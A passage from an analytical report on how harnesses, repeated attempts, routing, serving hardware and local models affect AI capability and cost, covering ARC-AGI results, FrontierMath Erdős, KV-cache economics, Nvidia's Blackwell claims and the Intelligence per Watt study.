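Whether the other 36 points are still available to gain depends on how the model is already deployed. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so people who use those products already have the benefit. For them, the gap between the harnesses shows how much a poor setup would lose, but it is little guide to what further work on deployment could add. A software company that still connects to the model in the older way could make the gain immediately by switching.

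### Tools and a searchable record

To use a tool, a model writes a command in an agreed format. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. The tool may be a search engine, a calculator or a programming environment. In a programming environment, the model can write a program that tries thousands of possibilities without error, instead of working through them in words.

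Fox and colleagues at Duke University separated the effect of memory from that of tools. Their baseline agent could already write files and run programs. With GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4% in the official test, this agent reached 24.0% on the public games. The researchers then added only a log file, where the harness recorded every action and the resulting board, and which the agent could search with code. The agent's score rose to 41.2%, and the average gain across several models was 18 points.

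They also varied the tools that GPT-5.5 could use with the log.

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also running Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

A complete log therefore helped little until the model could analyze it with programs. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. The agent wrote a simulator of the game, used it to find routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, the average was 34.2%. The log made little difference in games where the current board showed nearly everything the player needed.

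Summaries save space but can lose details that matter later. Keeping a full log outside the context window avoids this, and the model reads only the parts it needs. When Fox and colleagues had Codex condense its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, performance fell for the agent without the log but not for the agent with it.

Long contexts are also slow and expensive. Epoch AI found that adding 10,000 tokens delays the start of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer by 0.14 seconds when the context already holds 100,000 tokens, and by 0.32 seconds when it holds a million. For Claude Opus 5, the delay is 0.22 seconds at every length Epoch AI tested, but users still pay for every token. At Anthropic's prices, rereading 100,000 stored tokens costs 5 cents per request, and rereading 900,000 costs 45 cents. For an agent that makes a thousand requests, that adds up to $50 with 100,000 stored tokens and $450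 with 900,000.

Harnesses that people build for one task may not help with another. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The log is more general, since Fox and colleagues used the same short prompt for all 25 public games and a similar design for NetHack, a long dungeon game. But developers can study the public games, and agents with programming tools are not comparable with models that have none. The same caution applies to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which claims that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with a harness based on the log. Opus 5's official score is 30.16%, but the Strands developers ran their own test, apparently on the public games.

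Whether stronger models gain more depends on how one measures the gain. In NetHack, Fox and colleagues let each agent play five games in a row and took its best score. The log raised the average from 13.5% to 24.5% for GPT-5.6 and from 5.1% to 11.3% for the weaker Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 gained more points, but Kimi's score grew by a larger factor. The advantage of stronger models is clearer in Anthropic's web search test, described earlier, where Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from extra room for context.

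### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Another way to spend more computation is to run the model on the same problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 88% chance in 20. It needs 44 attempts to reach 99%.

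Someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. More attempts do not improve that figure. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a thousand, an accepted answer is right 91% of the time. This is why the method works best in areas such as formal mathematics and programming with automated tests.

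The formula also fails when errors are correlated. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average is 10%, and the formula with p = 10% predicts that 20 attempts will solve 88% of the problems. In fact they will solve 49%, because no number of attempts helps with the hard half. The results of Fox and colleagues show this pattern. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2% in a single run and 60.1% when they counted its best of five runs on each game. If every game had been an independent 41.2% chance, the second figure would have been about 93%. (Scores in these games are not all or nothing, so the comparison is rough.)

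Land, an independent researcher, built his system for ARC-AGI-2 around this problem. It makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. To vary the attempts, it presents the puzzle as text in some, as a picture in others and as a programming task in the rest. Three GPT-5.2 judges then each read all the attempts together, including the reasoning, and the system submits the two answers they rank highest, because ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses.

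The system solved 72.9% of the unpublished puzzles in the official test, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone and 37.6% for Opus 4.5 alone. It cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone. Land also compares his result with 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that entry is another developer's system built around Gemini. Testing rules switched off some of the system's tools in the official run, and failed requests probably raised the cost. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, the system scored 76.1% at half the cost.

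That public run shows where the gain came from. It contained 167 grids to solve.

| Way of choosing the answer | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answers | about 120 |
| Land's judges | 128 |
| A perfect checker | at least 144 |

The judges did better than a vote because models often make the same mistake. For one grid, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct attempt. But they missed a correct answer 17 times, often because they preferred the popular interpretation. Of the grids with a full set of attempts, six were answered correctly only from pictures, seven only from programs and two only from text, so varying the presentation helped. It did not help with the 21 grids that none of the 29 attempts got right.

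### Open mathematical problems at a fixed budget

Computers can check mathematical proofs almost perfectly. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, selected those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

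GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same budget and solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Most of Astra's attempts therefore went over the planned budget, using more than $540. The researchers counted only solutions that cost up to $300 at the correct prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of one of Erdős's oldest conjectures.

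Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about $200,000 of extra spending produced three more solutions. This comparison overstates how steeply returns fell, because some of the money was spent solving the same problems again and Problem 1 needed only a slightly larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom read the results as a sign that spending more produces more solutions, and they call for a systematic test.

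Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, two to five for each, and none succeeded. If every problem had shared the average success rate of all the repeated attempts, about 7%, three attempts at each would have solved around 12 problems instead of five. Some of the problems were fairly easy for Astra, but it had little or no chance on most of the others at these budgets. A perfect checker doesn't improve those chances, though Astra may have found some correct arguments that it could not write out in Lean. One 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

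Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. So Astra's failure to solve a problem did not mean that AI could not solve it. The count alone does not show whether a better model or more computation made the difference.

### Several agents and several models

The agent in Epoch AI's tests could also delegate. A lead agent splits a task, gives each part to another copy of the model with a fresh context, and combines the results. The copies can work at the same time, and none has to hold the whole task in its context. But each copy has to read the background it needs, and details can get lost when it reports back.

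So far, comparisons do not show much benefit from delegating to helper agents. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a test on conjectures about number sequences in which an agent with helpers, lasting memory and a to-do list did no better than a basic agent. On ARC-AGI-3, the start-up Symbolica AI used Opus 4.6 as a lead agent with four kinds of helpers, which explored the game, proposed theories, tested them and carried out solutions. It scored 39.0% under the current scoring rules, while Fox and colleagues scored 42.4% with the same model, a single agent and their log. In these puzzles each step depends on the last, so delegation may help more with work that divides easily, such as reading hundreds of documents.

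Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. The software can estimate a request's difficulty in advance, or try a cheap model first and pass the request to a more expensive one if the answer fails a check. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request, the expensive one costs 10 cents, and the cheap one succeeds on 80% of requests. With a reliable check, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents, 70% less than always using the expensive model. Land's system similarly saves money by stopping after eight attempts if they agree. It stopped early on 37 grids and got 36 right.

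A router can't complete a task that none of its models can do, so routing raises affordable capability and total work but not frontier capability. Combining different models' answers can also raise frontier capability, as Land's system does. Opus 4.5 was much weaker overall than GPT-5.2, but it was the only model to solve several of the puzzles from text.

### Expressing the gains as training compute

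In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the improvement from a tool or other technique as the increase in training compute that would raise performance by the same amount. To calculate it, researchers first test a family of models that differ in training compute, without the new technique. If their scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a tool that adds 15 points to one of these models is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 10^1.5, or about 32.

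The finding that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute is based on models that rarely reasoned at length or worked as agents. Snell and colleagues later found that a small model with more computation per problem could outperform one 14 times larger, if the small model already had some success on the problems. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped more when it was used for pre-training. The gains can be far larger in games with clear rules. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that 20 seconds of thought per hand improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

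Nobody outside OpenAI can make this calculation for Astra. The company does not disclose its models' training compute, and when ARC Prize published its results, no model had come close to 99% in the Standard harness. A cruder comparison is possible with Land's system, which solved 38% more puzzles than GPT-5.2 alone but spent 20 times as much per puzzle. Land notes that single models have sometimes improved more than this from one release to the next, nearly doubling their score on this benchmark.

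### How long the higher cost lasts

Ord argues in his essays on inference scaling that recent progress is more expensive than it looks, because companies pay for longer thinking on every task. By his reading of OpenAI's charts for o1, raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much thinking, while the same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much training. If reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer thinking, companies have to pay for its benefits each time they use the model.

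Epoch AI has replied that this burden doesn't last long for any given level of performance, because newer models reach that level with fewer or cheaper tokens. If prices fall ninefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the 20-fold extra cost of Land's system would disappear in about 17 months. Land wrote that models released after he submitted his system in December 2025 had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

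Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the falling price applies to tasks that AI can already do. It does not help someone who wants the hardest possible task done today, and by the time that task is cheap, the hardest possible task will be a new, more expensive one. Heavy users also compete with everyone else for the same chips. If one request in a hundred uses 100 times the usual computation, the total load roughly doubles.

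Whether the cost matters depends on what the answer is worth. A panel of people solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at $17 per puzzle, less than half the cost of Land's system. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution to an Erdős problem costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider arguably modest for an important open problem.

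## How much more work the same chips and power can do

Longer thinking and repeated attempts both use more tokens, so they take less chip time when the same chips can produce tokens faster. Token output can rise a lot, because a chip serving one user at a time leaves almost all of its arithmetic units idle.

### Why inference wastes arithmetic

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 50 billion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, it fills 50 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of that from memory to produce a single token. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks can read 8 terabytes a second, so a lone user gets at most:

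8,000 GB per second / 50 GB per token = 160 tokens per second

Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 100 billion operations, so 160 tokens take 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. The chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits. It therefore uses only 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

Batching lets the chip read the parameters once to produce tokens for many users. Each reading takes 6.25 milliseconds, enough time to do the arithmetic for about 310 tokens. A batch of 310 users would therefore keep the chip fully busy if it had nothing else to read. But to produce each user's token, the chip also has to read that user's KV cache. The table assumes one gigabyte of cache per user and 186 gigabytes of memory per chip, as in a GB200 rack.

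| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 157 | 157 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 80 GB | 100 | 3,000 | 6% |
| 136 (memory full) | 186 GB | 43 | 5,850 | 12% |
| Unlimited memory | No limit | Close to 0 | Almost 8,000 | 16% |

Batching raises output 37-fold before the memory is full. More memory would add little, because each token still requires reading a gigabyte of cache, and the chip can read only 8,000 gigabytes a second. The need for fast responses can limit the batch size well before memory does. If each user expects 100 tokens a second, the chip can serve only 30 users at once, and its total output is about half what it would be with the memory full.

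On real systems, serving each user faster can reduce a chip's output even more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports measurements for a family of open models with 1 trillion parameters. At 63 tokens a second per user, each GB300 chip produced 10,203 tokens a second, at $0.06 per million tokens. At 143 tokens a second per user, each chip produced 731 tokens a second, at $0.88 per million. Serving each user 2.3 times as fast cut each chip's output to about a fourteenth.

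Fixed delays probably explain part of this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that each step of generation loses about 5 milliseconds to communication, scheduling and similar overheads, whatever the batch size. At 143 tokens a second, a step that produces one token per user can last only 7 milliseconds, so these overheads leave about 2 milliseconds for everything else.

Reading a prompt (prefill) has the opposite problem. The model can process all the prompt's tokens at the same time, so one reading of the parameters serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI worked out both phases for Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip GB200 rack, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. If arithmetic and memory reads overlap perfectly, a batch of B users takes:

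Time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The first expression is the time for arithmetic. The second is the time for reading memory, which is 869 milliseconds to read the parameters about a thousand times, plus half a millisecond per user to read the caches. The two are equal at about 870 users. Up to that point, adding users raises total output, from about 1,150 tokens a second for one user to 667,000, because each read of the parameters serves all of them. Adding more users after that slows everyone down without raising total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the cache.

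Real racks do worse than this. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 measured runs of the similar Kimi K2.5, the best fit was 65% of peak speed for arithmetic and 30% for memory bandwidth. This is compatible with Fu's estimate that inference often uses less than 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because a chip may work at 65% of peak speed while it calculates but spend most of its time waiting for data. Running at peak speed would speed up memory reads by a factor of 3.3 and arithmetic by about 1.5, but engineers cannot recover all of that because the 30% figure also includes the time the chips need to exchange data.

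### What each technique relieves and what it costs

Quantization reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth a model needs, with some loss of accuracy. Storing the example model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 shrinks it to 25 gigabytes and doubles a single user's maximum speed to 320 tokens a second. But when the memory is full, the same change raises total output by only 18%, because the chip is reading mostly cache. Storing both the parameters and the caches in half as many bits raises total output 2.4-fold.

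A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but needs more memory for its inactive parameters. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters per token, so it does about 3% of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. With one user, the chips also read only the sub-networks that each token needs. Epoch AI estimates that this saving in reading disappears above roughly 100 users, because their tokens together need nearly all the sub-networks. The chips then read the whole model but do little arithmetic with it. Ignoring caches, keeping them fully busy takes about 31 times as many users as with a dense model.

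Developers can also design models with smaller caches. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed record of about 35 kilobytes per token, which requires three to four times as much arithmetic when the model relates new tokens to earlier ones. This is worthwhile on a chip whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size record in many of its layers. Developers have to choose such designs before training, so they cannot use them to shrink the cache of an existing model.

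Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic to reduce memory reads. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its parameters only once. It accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability a, a pass with k guesses produces on average:

1 + a + a² + … + a^k tokens

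If speculative decoding guesses four tokens ahead and each guess is right 80% of the time, one pass produces 3.4 tokens on average but needs the arithmetic for five. Epoch AI likewise estimates that the technique triples generation speed at a fixed batch size. Total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold, because the technique does not speed up prompt reading. Once arithmetic is the limit, wrong guesses take computing time from other users, which removes the benefit.

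Because prompt reading needs arithmetic and generation needs bandwidth, operators can combine the two on one chip. In chunked prefill, the chip processes part of a new prompt while it waits for the memory reads needed to generate other users' tokens. Operators can also give the two phases to different chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, where this division makes much fuller use of arithmetic and bandwidth without raising the peak speed of either. The disadvantage is that the prompt-reading chips must send large caches to the chips that generate text.

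Tests with realistic work show how long moving caches can take. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replays 393 recorded programming sessions from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In one test, serving software had cut each cache into thousands of small pieces, and one transfer in a hundred took more than 26 seconds. Sending larger blocks reduced that to an eighth of a second. In another test, scheduling more turns for generation between prompts raised output by 141%, but the median wait for an answer to begin grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are far too long for live use by the paper's standards, so this gain is useful only for work that nobody is waiting for.

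Reusing a cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory. An agent sends its whole history with every request. If the history has 100,000 tokens and the new part has 1,000, a server that has kept the cache can skip processing 99% of the prompt. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and while it served 384 agents, 91% of their input was already in its fast memory. A B200 server had room for 22 million tokens, and while it served 196 agents, 73% of their input was already there. The B300 has only 50% more memory but holds nearly twice as much cache, because the model's parameters take up the same space on both servers, which leaves nearly all the extra memory for caches.

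When caches no longer fit in a chip's fast memory, servers can move them to ordinary, slower memory. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, this offloading raised DeepSeek V4's output by 82% compared with recomputing the caches. But on older H200 chips, which have less fast memory, heavy offloading caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew. Software also has to send each request to the chip that holds its cache. In a test with the model MiniMax M3, four chips each kept a private quarter of the cache, and only 29% of the input was read from the cache, although 96% could have been.

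Mistakes in these systems can go unnoticed if a benchmark measures only speed. One program that combined cache reuse with separate chips for prompt reading put parts of the cache in the wrong place. In a test that hid 128 facts in a long text, the model found 2 before the error was fixed and all 128 afterward.

Wide links between chips ease the limits on both memory capacity and bandwidth, because all the chips in a rack can share one copy of the model. But racks are expensive, and smaller models may not need them. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, eight-chip servers did more work per dollar than 72-chip racks, though Quilici and colleagues expect better software to improve the racks' results.

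### An index for chips that serve agents

Because so many limits apply, a chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. Context length alone makes a large difference. Epoch AI calculated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. This 40-fold difference would be smaller for typical agents, because they reuse cached context, while Epoch AI treated every request as new.

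In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure meant for agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the report, by Jason Li, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the method. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and about 1,000 new tokens to process. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, one such context would take up about 9 gigabytes. The index therefore depends on memory capacity, bandwidth, links between chips and support for low precision, as well as on arithmetic.

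Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of the increase came from growth in total arithmetic, but each unit of peak arithmetic could also serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6). Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300, account for this shift. They provided about 73% of the inference capacity and 50% of the peak arithmetic.

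The index estimates what hardware could do and does not account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth figures are still right if every chip falls short by half, but if new chips fall further short because their software is less mature, the true growth was less than 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. By the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation. The VR200, from the upcoming Vera Rubin platform, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

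### Nvidia's twentyfold claim

Nvidia advertises a bigger jump from Hopper to Blackwell, based on a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The test, described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays recorded programming sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the highest number at which it still runs fast enough. In the easiest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens a second or faster, and 95% must start producing output within ten seconds.

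From this test, Nvidia claims that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200 chips do. Its table shows a larger ratio of almost 24, with 61,400 agents per megawatt against 2,600. That is about 16 watts of chip power per agent on the GB300 and 385 on the H200. The table uses a target of 30 tokens a second, which is not among the tiers that Artificial Analysis lists.

The comparison favors the newer system in at least one way. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup and warns that it may have more room for improvement. The power figures cover only the chips and their memory. Other processors, networking and cooling also use power, so a real data center would serve fewer agents per megawatt on either system.

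The gap between chips also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which even at 4 bits take up 0.8 of the 1.1 terabytes of fast memory in an eight-chip H200 server, leaving little space for caches. Nvidia's table gives 1.4 agents per H200, or about 11 for such a server, and 57.5 per GB300. This 41-fold difference per chip is far larger than the eightfold one in Epoch AI's index, although the two also assume different context lengths. A smaller model would leave the H200 much more room for caches and probably narrow the gap.

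Other measurements give smaller ratios. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI355X* reports that, for the Kimi K2.5 family, each H200 chip produces 792 tokens a second at 48 tokens a second per user. The GB300's 10,203 tokens a second is about 13 times as much, and each user is served faster, but the test settings may differ. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5.

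| Source | Comparison | What it measures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, from AgentPerf | GB300 and H200 | Agents per megawatt of chip power | 24× |
| Nvidia, from AgentPerf | GB300 and H200 | Agents per chip | 41× |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 and H200 | Tokens per chip | About 13× |
| Quilici and colleagues | B300 and H100 | Performance per dollar | 12× |
| Epoch AI's index | GB300 and H200 | Estimated agent capacity per chip | 8× |

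Blackwell is a large improvement, but the 20-fold gain over older chips does not always hold. With few users at a time, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same model Nvidia used for its claim. Nvidia's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data* advertises even larger gains for Blackwell Ultra, with up to 50 times better performance and 35 times lower cost. A company can get almost any "up to" ratio by choosing a speed that the older chip can barely reach, because the older chip's output is then close to zero.

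### What falling prices show

Prices reflect many things besides better chips and serving software. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For a fixed level of performance, Epoch AI reports that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues assume a ninefold annual fall, which is at the bottom of this range.

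A later Epoch AI estimate is also near the low end. The cost of answering a question from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell about 13-fold a year for models that score at least 81.25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Epoch AI tracked this cost only from 2023 and extrapolated backwards for earlier years. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT, also finds an exponential fall. It combines Epoch AI's benchmark results with old Artificial Analysis prices from the Internet Archive, and covers mathematics and programming as well as science questions.

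The cost of a task can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a reasoning model writes 20 times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure avoids this problem because it measures the cost of a whole answer. But it covers a single multiple-choice test, and a cheap model that matches an older one on that test may still be worse at long programming tasks.

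Even a perfect price index would not isolate serving efficiency. A given score becomes cheaper to reach when developers train smaller models that achieve it, chips or serving software improve, or a company accepts a lower profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot AI serves Kimi K2.6 close to cost. A company that gave up a margin as large as OpenAI's could roughly halve its price once, without producing more tokens per chip.

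The 12-fold gain per dollar from the H100 (2022) to the B300 (2025) is about 2.3-fold a year. If prices at fixed performance fall 13-fold a year, that leaves a factor of between five and six for better and smaller models, other improvements in serving, and profit margins. This split between hardware and everything else is only approximate, because the 12-fold gain comes from one model and includes some software tuned for the new chips. Still, people who cite falling prices as proof of better deployment are probably attributing to deployment a good deal of progress that came from better training.

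### Which gains can happen again

Most techniques for serving models more efficiently have a limit. Epoch AI estimates from a fitted model that software can make arithmetic at most 1.5 times as fast and memory reads at most 3.3 times as fast. Dettmers argues that the gains from lower precision are also nearly exhausted. Caching saves a lot of computation when a server goes from recomputing all its input to reusing 95% of it, but further caching can only save work on the remaining 5%.

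Gains from new chips are more repeatable. Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 fits badly with a 12-fold gain between the H100 and the B300. But some of that gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, the sort of one-time feature he describes, and the smaller gain with the VR200 fits his view better. A 2.2-fold gain with each generation would still be fast progress, if manufacturers can sustain it.

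Memory bandwidth may be harder to improve than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found in 2023 that bandwidth doubled about every four years and arithmetic speed every 2.3 years. At those rates, each generation of chips would leave more of its arithmetic capacity unused. Manufacturers have since put more emphasis on memory. Epoch AI now estimates that the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, mostly because companies are buying more chips.

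Longer tasks use up part of these gains. Nvidia, citing OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, says one agentic request takes 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. A developer that doubles the output of its chips can serve twice as many people, let its model think twice as long, or offer a model with about twice as many active parameters at the old price. Of these, only longer thinking or a larger model can raise frontier capability, so more efficient serving can lead developers to offer larger models.

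Serving software also improves after each new model's release, partly because it handles the new model poorly at first. Artificial Analysis saw setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. For the first week after Kimi K3 came out, the standard version of vLLM was unusable for long sessions on AMD's MI355X chips. Engineers have to redo some of this work for every new design, so the speedups they report after each release do not fully compound from year to year.

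## What small models can do on laptops, phones and robots

A data center gets most of its output from serving many people at once. A laptop or phone usually serves one person, so it has to read the model from memory again for every token it generates. It also has less memory and power. If small models can handle most requests within these limits, many users have little need for a larger one.

### A million queries for local models

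In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI measured how much of today's AI use could move to people's own machines. They call a model local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, and they tested more than 20 such models on about a million queries. Half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, many about mathematics and science. Another 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every query was single-turn (one message and one answer).

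The exams have answer keys, and a language model checked the reasoning answers against reference answers. Chat prompts rarely have one correct answer, so a judge model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. A win or a tie counted as success. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing the local answers with its own. The best local model scored 89.2% on this chat test and GPT-5 only 81.9%, so the test is probably a poor guide to performance on anything harder than ordinary conversation.

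The measure in the paper's title is the share of queries a model answers successfully, divided by the average power the chip draws. The table shows the best local model and hardware of each year. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Year | Model (total parameters) | Hardware | Success rate | Success rate per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion) | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | 23.2% | 0.08% | 293 W |
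| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion) | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | 48.7% | 0.18% | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB | 71.3% | 0.42% | 171 W |

Success per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Newer models raised the success rate by a factor of 3.1, and newer chips cut power by a factor of 1.7. Neither change came from using a fixed model better. Between 2023 and 2024, the success rate doubled with a model a sixth as large, a clear gain from better training. Between 2024 and 2025, part of the gain came with a larger model, even on personal computers. The total number of parameters grew 15-fold, which the Mac's larger memory made possible. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, is a mixture of experts with only about 5 billion active parameters, by OpenAI's figures, so it runs quickly despite its size.

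The 2023 starting point of 23.2% may also be too low. The paper lists the 2023 model as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the version without instruction tuning. If the researchers used that version, people could already get better chat answers from a local model in 2023 than from the one tested.

### What the 88.7% counts

The paper's best-known figure, that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries, combines the results of 20 or more models. A query counts as answered if at least one of them got it right. No single model reaches 88.7%, so to match that rate a user would have to know which model to ask for each query before seeing any answers.

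Pooling many models raises such a figure even if they all guess at random. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, at least one of 20 randomly guessing models would pick the right option 88% of the time. Real models do far better than guessing and have different strengths, but some of the 17-point advantage over the best single model is luck of this kind. The pooled local models also outscore the closed ones on three of the four sets of queries. But on those three, the paper's figure for the closed models equals the score of the best single closed model, so only the local models benefit from a perfect choice of model for each query.

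The 88.7% is close to the plain average of the pooled models' results on the four sets, so it is also not a share of real use. The pooled models reach 97.8% on chat, 88.3% on reasoning, 92.4% on MMLU-Pro and 77.0% on SuperGPQA. An appendix instead gives 63.0% for reasoning, which would lower the average to about 83%. Coverage also varies by subject, from more than 93% in creative fields to 60% in architecture and engineering.

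Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a more realistic arrangement, in which a router sends easy queries to four small models on a Mac and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. A perfect router would cut energy use by 80% compared with sending everything to the large model. A router that chooses correctly 80% of the time would cut it by 64%.

The researchers acknowledge that most of that saving comes from using smaller models, not from running them at home. When Nvidia's B200 data-center chip handles one query at a time, it gives 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the Mac. When it runs GPT-OSS-120B on batches of 64 queries, it gives about 31 times as many. Running the small models in a data center would therefore save more energy. Privacy and unreliable internet connections are better reasons to run them locally.

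### From single answers to long tasks

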